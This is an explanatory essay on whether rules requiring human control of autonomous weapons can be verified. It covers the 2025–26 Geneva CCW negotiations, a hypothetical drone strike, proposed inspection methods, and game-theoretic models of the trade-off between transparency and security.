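# Verifying autonomous weapons rules without real-time disclosure

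## What would an autonomous weapons rule require, and what would it mean to verify it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not use artificial intelligence. A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a distant human operator orders each attack. The two can share an airframe, a camera and a warhead, but they differ in what the user knows at launch. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

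States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in Geneva. They have argued mainly about what the rules should forbid and whether they should be legally binding. But a state that gives up a military advantage will also want to know whether its enemy has done the same, and how anyone could check depends on exactly what the rule says.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military autonomy often start from the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person orders the attack. The crew of an American Reaper drone, for example, watches video in a ground station and releases each missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships has such a mode, in which it tracks incoming missiles by radar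 and fires too quickly for a sailor to approve each burst. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, then dives into it.

The Reaper is remotely operated. The Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy are autonomous weapon systems, because being able to interrupt an attack is not the same as ordering it. Neither weapon is new. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recount that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty in 2012 and pointed to close-in guns and sentry systems as forerunners of the weapons they feared. The autonomous weapons of that time had caused little public concern, which may explain why governments did not act quickly.

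Newer weapons fit the scheme less well. Citing the *Guardian*, the Hungarian science site Qubit describes drones in the Russia-Ukraine war with a "last-mile" capability, meaning that software takes over the controls on the final approach (*A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát*, 2026). It is unclear whether a human is still deciding the attack in such cases.

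The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which drafts texts for the Geneva talks, has produced a usable test. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes weapons and technological components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the group adopted in September 2026 adds an exclusion for cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack determines the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

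On that test, a last-mile drone falls outside the definition if its pilot has chosen one particular tank and the software only steers towards it. The drone meets the definition if the software may switch to another vehicle when it loses the first. Both drones would look the same in flight and leave the same wreckage. Telling them apart is already difficult in practice. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports activists' claims that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a wide scale. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a given attack.

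### What each kind of rule would oblige an inspector to find out

Some proposals would ban a class of weapon outright. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, as Anews reports. An inspector would have to establish whether a weapon falls under the ban. For a weapon that targets people, this depends on its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, and whether that pattern describes a person or an object such as a tank. Unpredictability is harder to establish because it depends on how the system would behave across all the conditions it might meet. In either case, the inspector would also have to establish that the state has no hidden stock of banned weapons, which is a long-standing problem in arms control.

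In its strict form, a human-control rule requires an accountable human to select the target and order each attack. Owning the weapon proves very little about compliance, because a state could keep drones with an autonomous mode for years without breaking the rule, provided it never used that mode. The inspector would have to find out, for every attack, who gave the order, whether that person had chosen this target, whether the order came before the attack, and whether the weapon was acting on it. The last check matters because an operator can press a button that no longer does anything.

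A rule may also limit how a state uses a weapon that remains autonomous. Under the experts' September text, again according to 日本時事新聞, states would suitably limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical area, and keep the ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. An inspector would need to compare the settings in force at launch (the permitted targets, boundary and time limit) with where, when and what the weapon struck. Outsiders can often establish the details of the strike, for example by locating the crater, but they cannot see the settings. Unless the state fixed the settings in some form before the attack, it can later claim a boundary that includes the place it struck.

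One treaty can combine these approaches, as the ICRC's package already does with prohibitions and restrictions, but they are not interchangeable. The September text calls for operation under responsible human command and control, which is looser than a strict human-control rule requiring a person to order each attack. A commander who sends out a Harpy-like weapon for two hours over a defined area could arguably satisfy the September text without choosing any of the targets. The strict rule is clearer, since either a person ordered a given attack or nobody did, but it requires a separate finding for every attack in a war.

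### One strike at a bridge

Suppose States A and B are at war, and both have joined a treaty with a strict human-control rule. At 14:07 on 3 March, one of A's drones destroys a truck beside a bridge in B's territory and kills its two occupants. This model of drone has one mode in which an operator orders each attack and another in which the software selects targets within a set area. A's government says that a sergeant watched the truck for several minutes and gave the order at 14:06. B's government says that its jammers had cut the drone's radio link at 14:03, so nobody could have ordered the attack.

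Monitoring means collecting information about what a state does. For the bridge strike, this could include satellite pictures of the bridge, fragments of the missile, B's jamming logs, and A's own video and command log if A hands them over. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a state has kept a rule. People often confuse the two, which would be a mistake here. A hundred photographs of the burnt truck would be excellent monitoring and would establish that a drone hit it, but they would contribute almost nothing to verification because none of them bears on who or what selected the truck.

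The treaty organisation judges the case. It raises a false alarm if it finds A guilty when the sergeant did give the order, and it misses a violation if it clears A when the software selected the truck. It can also decline to decide, and it should do so when it has only the photographs.

If the organisation demands stronger proof before condemning anyone, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. How bad this trade-off is depends on how common violations are. Suppose the organisation examines 1,000 attacks, of which 10 broke the rule, and its method misses a fifth of violations and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of lawful attacks. It will catch 8 violations but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one accusation in seven will be correct. A method that seems reliable for a single strike could therefore be close to useless over a whole war, and it would do the most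 harm to states that nearly always comply.

Detection delay is the time between a violation and its discovery by the other parties. If the software did select the truck, and the organisation establishes this in September of the following year, the delay is eighteen months. It is measured from the violation at 14:07 on 3 March, regardless of when B complains. During the delay, A may continue to use the autonomous mode, and the war may end.

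### The law after November 2026

No treaty yet contains a rule of this kind. The general rules of international humanitarian law, which protect civilians and limit how wars are fought, apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. States disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and restrictions, and they debate this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW regulates weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it.

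The expert group's previous mandate, repeated in a CCW document (2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted those elements on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported that the ICRC objected that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly restated general principles.

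On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and can act by majority vote, adopted a resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiating an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞, the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Three weeks later, from 16 to 21 November, the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and one objection can block them. The parties could not agree on an agenda, but they did adopt a final document. According to 日本時事新聞, it gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group will consider how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will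 meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028 with a recommendation on legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

Some press reports overstated this. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, in *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), wrote that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an observer who favours a treaty, describes how the word was removed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said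 "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Around 100 countries had supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to a Reuters report summarised by Khaama Press. The seven that wanted to move fastest, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, called for a draft protocol within a year and 25 days of meetings in 2027 to write it. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating rather than in another round of discussion. The figure of 100 is not directly comparable with the 163 votes in New York, because the General Assembly has more members than the convention and a government can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without having decided that it should be binding.

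The United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It said states could apply such a document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029. According to Løvold, Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Israel also opposed a binding instrument, and ABC Color names Israel, Russia and the United States as the main source of the deadlock.

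Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument "is still open", Anews reports. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are fair. The experts used to collect elements for a text and must now produce the text itself, which is some progress. But they still need consensus, so the states that removed "negotiate" in November can block a protocol in 2028. This forum looks unlikely to produce a binding human-control rule by then. Løvold concludes that governments serious about one will have to make it elsewhere, presumably without the major military powers that opposed it in Geneva.

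A human-control rule has to work in cases like the strike at the bridge. A's video and command log, if A kept them, would settle that case. The video would show what the sergeant saw, and the log would show whether an order left the ground station, when it left, and whether the drone received it through the jamming. But the video would also show B how sharply A's camera resolves a truck from that height and which vehicles A thinks are worth a missile. The log would reveal how the radio link survived, how long A takes from sighting to firing, and perhaps where the sergeant was sitting. B could use all of this on 4 March. A therefore cannot prove that a human ordered the attack without handing over data that helps the army it is fighting. Scholars of arms control call this the transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance may also help an adversary fight. The trade-off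 is especially severe for a human-control rule because the same data contain both the proof and the secrets.

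## Why can an inspection not settle the matter before a weapon is used?

Peacetime inspection works badly for a weapon whose legality depends on its software, although much of arms control has worked roughly this way, with inspectors counting tanks or measuring missiles. If inspectors had established before the war that State A's drones could not attack without an operator's order, State A would not need to hand over its video and command log. Inspecting the drones in a hangar would reveal nothing about a battle.

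### One drone, two programs

The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that the same uncrewed aircraft could attack under remote control or by itself, and that "the only difference would consist in the control software". When an operator is in charge of the drone at the bridge, its program holds the missile until an order arrives from the ground station. In autonomous mode, the program releases the missile when its recognition software matches the camera image to a permitted target. A human-control rule allows recognition software that helps an operator find vehicles. If the drone already has it, a programmer may need to change only the condition for release, and nobody could see that change from outside. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, list the difficulty of telling prohibited systems from permitted ones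 among the factors that determine which compliance measures a treaty needs, and in this case that difficulty is about as great as it can be.

According to Lawfare, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismael Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industries, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but he acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. A factory inspection could at best have confirmed that capability, which Demir had already conceded, and could not have established what happened in Libya.

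Inspectors could ask to read the code, but Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive. B could learn from A's code which vehicles the recognition software misses and what the drone does when jamming cuts its radio link. B might also find a flaw that let it crash or capture the drone, and every other drone running the same code would have the same flaw. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies in peacetime too.

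Even full access might not produce an answer. Part of the code may be a neural network, whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training rather than from instructions a person wrote. Researchers are developing methods to work out what the parts of such networks do, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. They contrast this with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked identical from outside to the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no equivalent measurement for AI that would reveal harmful behaviour before it occurs. Their position paper covers military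 AI in general and does not report a test on drones.

A clean result would not stay reliable either. Altmann notes that a state could load software that allows autonomous attack soon after the inspectors left. New code would not be suspicious in itself, because armies have ordinary reasons to update drone software, such as coping with a new jammer. A's drone at the bridge already has both modes, so it would not need an update. Even a perfect inspection of it would confirm only the undisputed fact that its operators could choose between them.

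### Why some weapons are easier to check than others

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Nearly all military technology also has civilian uses, and the paper measures two properties of such technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can turn a civilian version into a weapon. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch violations. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the technology's cost and range of uses. When integration is high, inspections are riskier because an inspector examining one item can learn about many others.

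Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies. A few changed so much over time that they count twice or more, which gives 29 episodes.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology | Agreements on both |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical technology, early long-range rockets | Agreements on three, with intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology |
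| High | High | 16 | Aircraft, armoured vehicles, warships | Agreements on all, though victors imposed three of them; limited inspections or none |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, space technology from 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no verification protocol |

They call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". In that case, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but the inspections would reveal more than states can accept.

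Anti-satellite weapons raise a problem similar to that of the two-mode drone, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

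Long-range missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed after Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space launchers had become larger and visibly different. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. Technologies can therefore become easier to distinguish when their designs diverge, which gives some hope for telling autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones if states build them differently.

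This framework needs some adapting to fit a human-control rule, because it separates military from civilian use, not autonomous from remotely operated weapons. An armed Reaper is plainly military, but that does not show whether it is autonomous. The same features can still be used to compare autonomous and remotely operated drones. The two kinds may look alike, come from the same factory and fly from the same base, and converting one into the other may take only a software upload. Armed forces also use drones for many different jobs, so integration is high. On this reading, a ban on weapons that differ only in software belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about military AI. They expect that any signs of its purpose would lie deep in source code that states will not disclose.

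The count is weaker evidence than the reasoning. It includes only five episodes, and one of them, motor vehicles, is coded as having no attempt at limits. In the summary of results, chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology receive the same scores, low for military integration and high for civilian integration. Yet the biological case is placed in the dead zone, while the chemical case, where states did agree on inspections, is placed among the easier ones. This raises the suspicion that knowing the outcome influenced the sorting.

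### The American commission's verdict in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, considered a ban on autonomous weapons in a chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). NSCAI wrote that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". It saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would probably refuse.

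Altmann wants a ban and the commission opposed a global one, but they give almost the same account of why inspections would fail, so the point does not seem to depend on politics. The commission's account alone would be easier to discount as convenient, because the commission also had other reasons to oppose a ban. It noted that states had not agreed on a definition, and it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty.

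The commissioners did not regard the problem as permanent, and they urged the US Departments of Defense and Energy to lead research into ways of showing that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details. They suggested, among other things, that weapons could produce records of their operation which outsiders could authenticate and spot-check if they suspected a violation. This is close to the sealed-record scheme that Altmann favours.

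### Inspecting less of the weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification* that sceptics wrongly treat a weapon as one block of code that inspectors must read in full. A drone has separate subsystems for functions such as navigation, communication and firing, and inspectors need to see only those that bear on the rule. A state would open the firing subsystem as a "verification zone" and keep the others, including the operating system, closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that AI might control anything in a closed zone, then trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. They could certify the drone if orders to fire could come only through open zones that lead back to a human, but not if an order could come from a closed zone.

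Designers could separate the zones physically, with no connection between them. Or they could install a "checkpoint", a small program that blocks unauthorised instructions and is short enough for an inspector to understand. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but stop it from ordering the drone to fire.

Mittelsteadt's scheme can handle unreadable neural networks because the inspector only has to check whether a network's output can reach the trigger, not predict what the network would do. But if the AI supplies the coordinates and a person only approves them, it is doubtful that a human has selected the target, as the strict rule requires. A checkpoint on the drone could also confirm that an order came from the ground station without showing whether a person or another program sent it. Mittelsteadt concedes that checkpoints could slow a weapon down, that greater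 openness increases the risk of cyberattack, and that the subsystems of existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide up. His scheme therefore looks more useful for future weapons than for those already in service.

Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips, processors specialised for the calculations that AI systems perform, which would reveal less than reading code. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. He calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be fast enough for a small drone. The presence or absence of an AI chip is also weak evidence of whether a weapon complies with a human-control rule, because a remotely operated drone may lawfully carry one for navigation and a weapon like the Harpy can be autonomous without any AI.

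Mittelsteadt suggests keeping a hash of the approved software to detect new code after an inspection. A hash is a short value computed from data that changes if any bit of the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. Inspectors could compute the hash again on a later visit, or a device on the weapon could compute it at intervals and broadcast the result. A mismatch would prove that somebody had altered the software, but not whether they had added an autonomous mode or repaired the radio. If the software were updated often during a war, inspectors would have to keep re-examining the code to find out. A drone with both autonomous and human-controlled modes installed would produce the same hash whichever mode its operators chose.

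Another option is to scramble the code so that it still runs but nobody can read it. Inspectors could then store and compare the code itself. But according to Mittelsteadt, an attacker needed only about a day to undo the best scrambling methods of the time.

Mittelsteadt's most unusual proposal relies on Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic emissions that electronics give off while processing code. A complex weapon's emissions are too garbled for anyone to identify its algorithms from them, which Mittelsteadt considers an advantage because the algorithms stay secret. A sensor on the drone would be trained on the emission patterns of the approved code and would alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Unlike a hash, such a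 sensor might detect a switch to autonomous mode if it had been trained only on the patterns of remote control.

Mittelsteadt lists several obstacles. Emissions change as chips wear out, power lines and radar jammers interfere with them, and neural networks may produce different emissions when their input data change. Even a sensor with a high detection rate might often raise false alarms, which matters a great deal if nearly all flights are lawful. To catch a change of mode, the sensor would have to work during the attack, so this would not be an inspection before use.

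He fairly describes all this as "a list of possibilities, not answers". The checks could make cheating harder, and some could show that a weapon had changed since the last visit, but none could establish in advance that a human would order the weapon's next attack.

### A ban that inspectors could check

Inspection would be much easier under a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, which Altmann thinks would be best for both international security and verification. Inspectors would not have to determine who controls the weapon, because no uncrewed vehicle could lawfully carry one. They could look for bomb bays, machine guns, and attachment points under the wings. Europe has experience with such inspections from the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, under which states inspect each other's forces and observe manoeuvres.

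But Altmann also thinks that, for armed uncrewed aircraft, "this train has left the station". In 2024 he counted around 40 countries that had them and around 30 that produced or were developing them, and he did not expect countries to give them up. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons was still possible because armies did not yet depend on them. He believed that weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. The Harpy seems to contradict this, since it searches an area for radars to attack. He also warned that a ban might no longer be possible in a few years.

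The broader ban may be harder to check than Altmann suggests. The external signs he describes suit large aircraft, but a soldier can hang a grenade from a shop-bought quadcopter in minutes. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards, partly because many military models look like civilian ones. A ban on only large armed drones would avoid much of this problem, but would leave out many of the weapons a human-control rule is supposed to cover.

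### Could a state hide a whole programme?

Even if inspectors cannot certify an individual drone, they might notice an army preparing to use thousands of autonomous ones. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud and Altmann argue that national intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a serious strategic threat. They also propose routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, build and store remotely operated or nearly autonomous systems.

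The argument has some force. A commander would be reckless to rely on autonomous weapons that nobody had tested in different terrain and weather. Large exercises are hard to hide and involve many people who might talk. Observers might notice that there were too few control stations for the number of drones in the air, or that the drones reacted faster than any operator could.

But much of this preparation would look like lawful work on remotely operated drones. Engineers could also run the autonomous software in the background during ordinary missions, without letting it fire, and compare its choices with the operator's. Vaynman and Volpe warn that even heavy spending on intelligence may not be enough when violations resemble permitted behaviour. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on intelligence and had no inspections, but battleships are easier to detect because they have heavy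 armour and large guns and take years to build.

Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that effective verification should detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Intelligence might meet that standard for a new kind of autonomous weapon that a state has to develop from scratch. It probably would not meet it for a fleet of remotely operated drones that technicians could convert to autonomous operation overnight.

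Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, states may do better to regulate behaviour than to limit capabilities. They acknowledge that states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A strict human-control rule regulates behaviour, so evidence of compliance has to come from the attacks themselves.

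## Why do armed forces refuse real-time monitoring?

Real-time monitoring here means giving an outside body data on military operations while they are under way. State A, for example, could send the treaty organisation a copy of the video its drone already sends to the operator, along with the operator's commands. Analysts there would see the sergeant give the order at 14:06, or see that nobody gave one. This could settle some disputes within minutes, but anyone who read the data could also use them to shoot down the drone and kill the sergeant.

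### What a live feed would give away

To match a feed to a strike, the organisation would need to know where the drone is. If B learned this too, its gunners would know where to aim. If the feed began at take-off, B would also learn where A launches its drones. A feed from the operator's console could expose the ground station through its network connection or radio signals, and the operators of small drones may be within artillery range.

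B could learn more from all the feeds together than from any one of them. It could count them to find out how many drones A had in the air, and map them to see which areas A wasn't watching. A cluster of new feeds above a quiet stretch of the front would suggest that an attack was coming. B could also measure how long A's operators usually take to fire at a vehicle after sighting it. If they usually take four minutes, a driver who can cross an open road in two is unlikely to be hit.

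Like the stored video and command log, a live feed would also expose details about the equipment, such as the camera's range and the link's resistance to jamming. If the drone always circles for two minutes after losing its link and then flies home in a straight line, B can wait for it along that line. If the recognition software labels a plywood decoy as a tank, B will build more decoys.

Encryption would stop outsiders from reading the feed, but the organisation has to be able to read it. A could send less, perhaps only a statement with each attack that a human had ordered it, but the organisation would then have to take A's word for the fact in dispute. The timing of the messages would still reveal the pace of A's attacks, and a drone that transmitted them would reveal its position to anyone with a direction finder.

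### Jammed links and leaking inspectors

B claims that its jammers cut the drone's link at 14:03. If so, they would probably have cut a live feed from the drone as well, and the organisation would have no data from the three minutes before the alleged order. It would have to decide whether to treat a missing feed as a violation. If it did, B could put A in violation by jamming A's drone. If it didn't, A could switch off the transmitter whenever it wanted to use the autonomous mode. Armed forces also have a legitimate reason to stop transmitting, since it gives away their position. A console could send its feed by cable, which the jammers couldn't reach, but this would show only that an order left the ground station, not that the drone received it.

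The volume of data is a smaller problem. At 4 megabits a second, a plausible rate for compressed video, 1,000 drones would produce about 43 terabytes a day. Much of this would have to travel over links that A needs for fighting, and whoever received it would have to examine it.

The organisation itself might also leak. If one of its analysts worked for B's intelligence service, B would not have to break any codes. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by telling each side only whether the other was complying, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret.

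### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their arms because monitoring for cheating also changes who would win a war. They reason that arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong at lower cost. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could let the other side inspect whatever it liked.

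In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. They bargain over a prize worth 1 in each period, such as disputed territory. At the start of a period, the monitoring state either begins a conflict (which could be a war or an arms race) or offers a way to divide the prize. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. If the investment fails, the state can try again. If it succeeds, everyone finds out immediately, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining.

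Under an arms control deal, the arming state does not invest and receives a larger share of the prize in return. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, they go back to the situation without a deal, in which the arming state invests whenever it can and the monitoring state may respond with conflict. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
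|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff in the next period is worth now, as a fraction | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an investment | To be found |
| k | Cost of investing for one period | 0.05 |
| W | Value of conflict to the arming state once it has the new arms | W − V = 3 |
| V | Value to the arming state of being caught and losing the deal | W − V = 3 |
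| S | Total value the two states save by keeping the deal | 0.5 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining the advantage W − V, discounted because it arrives in the next period, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. The monitoring state can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, because it would be better off without the deal if it offered more. A cheater loses this reward if its investment succeeds, because success ends the deal, or if the investment fails and the monitoring state detects it. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to λ + τ(1 − λ).

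With the values in the table, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.235. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.0475 + 0.4275τ. The loss outweighs the temptation when τ is at least 0.1875 ÷ 0.4275, which is about 0.44. The monitoring state therefore needs satellites and spies that catch at least about 44 per cent of attempts in the period when they happen.

The required chance of detection depends heavily on how easily a state can arm. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and everything else stays the same, the requirement rises from 0.44 to about 0.76. This is a problem for a human-control rule, because a state could quickly convert remotely operated drones. The formula also assumes that everyone notices successful arming, but a state that secretly acquired an autonomous mode would have good reason to hide it. The true requirement is therefore probably higher than the formula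 gives.

### Why inspectors may not rescue the deal

If satellites and spies are not good enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. This raises τ, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, since inspectors can learn where to strike. A deal with inspectors has to meet two conditions. The inequality above must still hold, with the higher τ and with S and V adjusted for the possibility that the monitoring state punishes cheating by attacking while its inspectors are in place. Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough monitoring the transparency requirement. They add a security requirement:

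1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the value of conflict to the monitoring state when it has the inspectors' information, and V is what the arming state would get without a deal after expelling them. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over all periods, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side is the total the two states could get by abandoning the deal, the monitoring state by attacking and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the current period's prize, which they have already divided. If the total exceeds 20, no division can keep both states in the deal.

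To see how this can happen, suppose that conflict without inspectors is worth 15.5 to the monitoring state and 4 to the arming state, and that new arms would raise the arming state's value to 7. These numbers are invented but fit the example, since conflict destroys 0.5 of the 20, which matches S, and the gain from arming is still 3. The security requirement holds only if M is no more than about 15.75, so inspections can improve the monitoring state's prospects by about 0.25 before the deal collapses.

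Now suppose that satellites and spies alone give a τ of 0.2, which is too low, and that each further 0.1 gained through inspections shifts 0.1 of the value of conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state. The transparency requirement rises to about 0.51, because a monitoring state with better prospects in war will concede less to preserve the deal. But the security requirement limits τ to about 0.45, so any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe. If each further 0.1 shifted only 0.05, any τ between about 0.47 and 0.71 would meet both requirements.

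Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections have no effect on a conflict, a deal is always possible, provided that periods are short enough for the monitoring state to react in time. This holds however tempting it is to cheat, and even if monitoring is imperfect. They also find that, without a deal, the arming state keeps monitors out to protect its prospects in war, even though everyone knows that it is arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

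In the basic model only one state can arm, but a human-control rule would bind both sides. Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor each other in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and the results are similar. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, the two make no deal in which both admit monitors.

The model concerns states that are deciding whether to fight, so it understates the risk of a battlefield feed. In the model, the monitoring state may learn something useful and still not attack, because it would lose the benefits of the deal. In the bridge example, B is already at war with A and would lose very little by using A's data the same afternoon.

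### What the historical cases support

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, and senior US officials concluded that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on Gregory Koblentz's work, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to stay alive. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request might endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

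The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that Iraq feared espionage. That fear may not have been its only motive, since it planned to resume its weapons programmes after sanctions ended and had earlier concealed most of its biological programme. Coe and Vaynman also argue that, without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the 2003 invasion. That claim is much harder to establish, because Washington was already trying to remove Saddam.

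Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to accompany any limits on armies and air forces, but Britain worried that they would reveal its weakness. Both countries believed that the Allies' earlier intrusive supervision of defeated Germany had worked. But the British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw what one called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn the state of US defences in the Philippines. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft.

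An army with autonomous weapons could want secrecy to conceal their weaknesses. If its drones miss half their targets or lose their communication links in heavy rain, the army may be more anxious to hide this than anything the drones do well.

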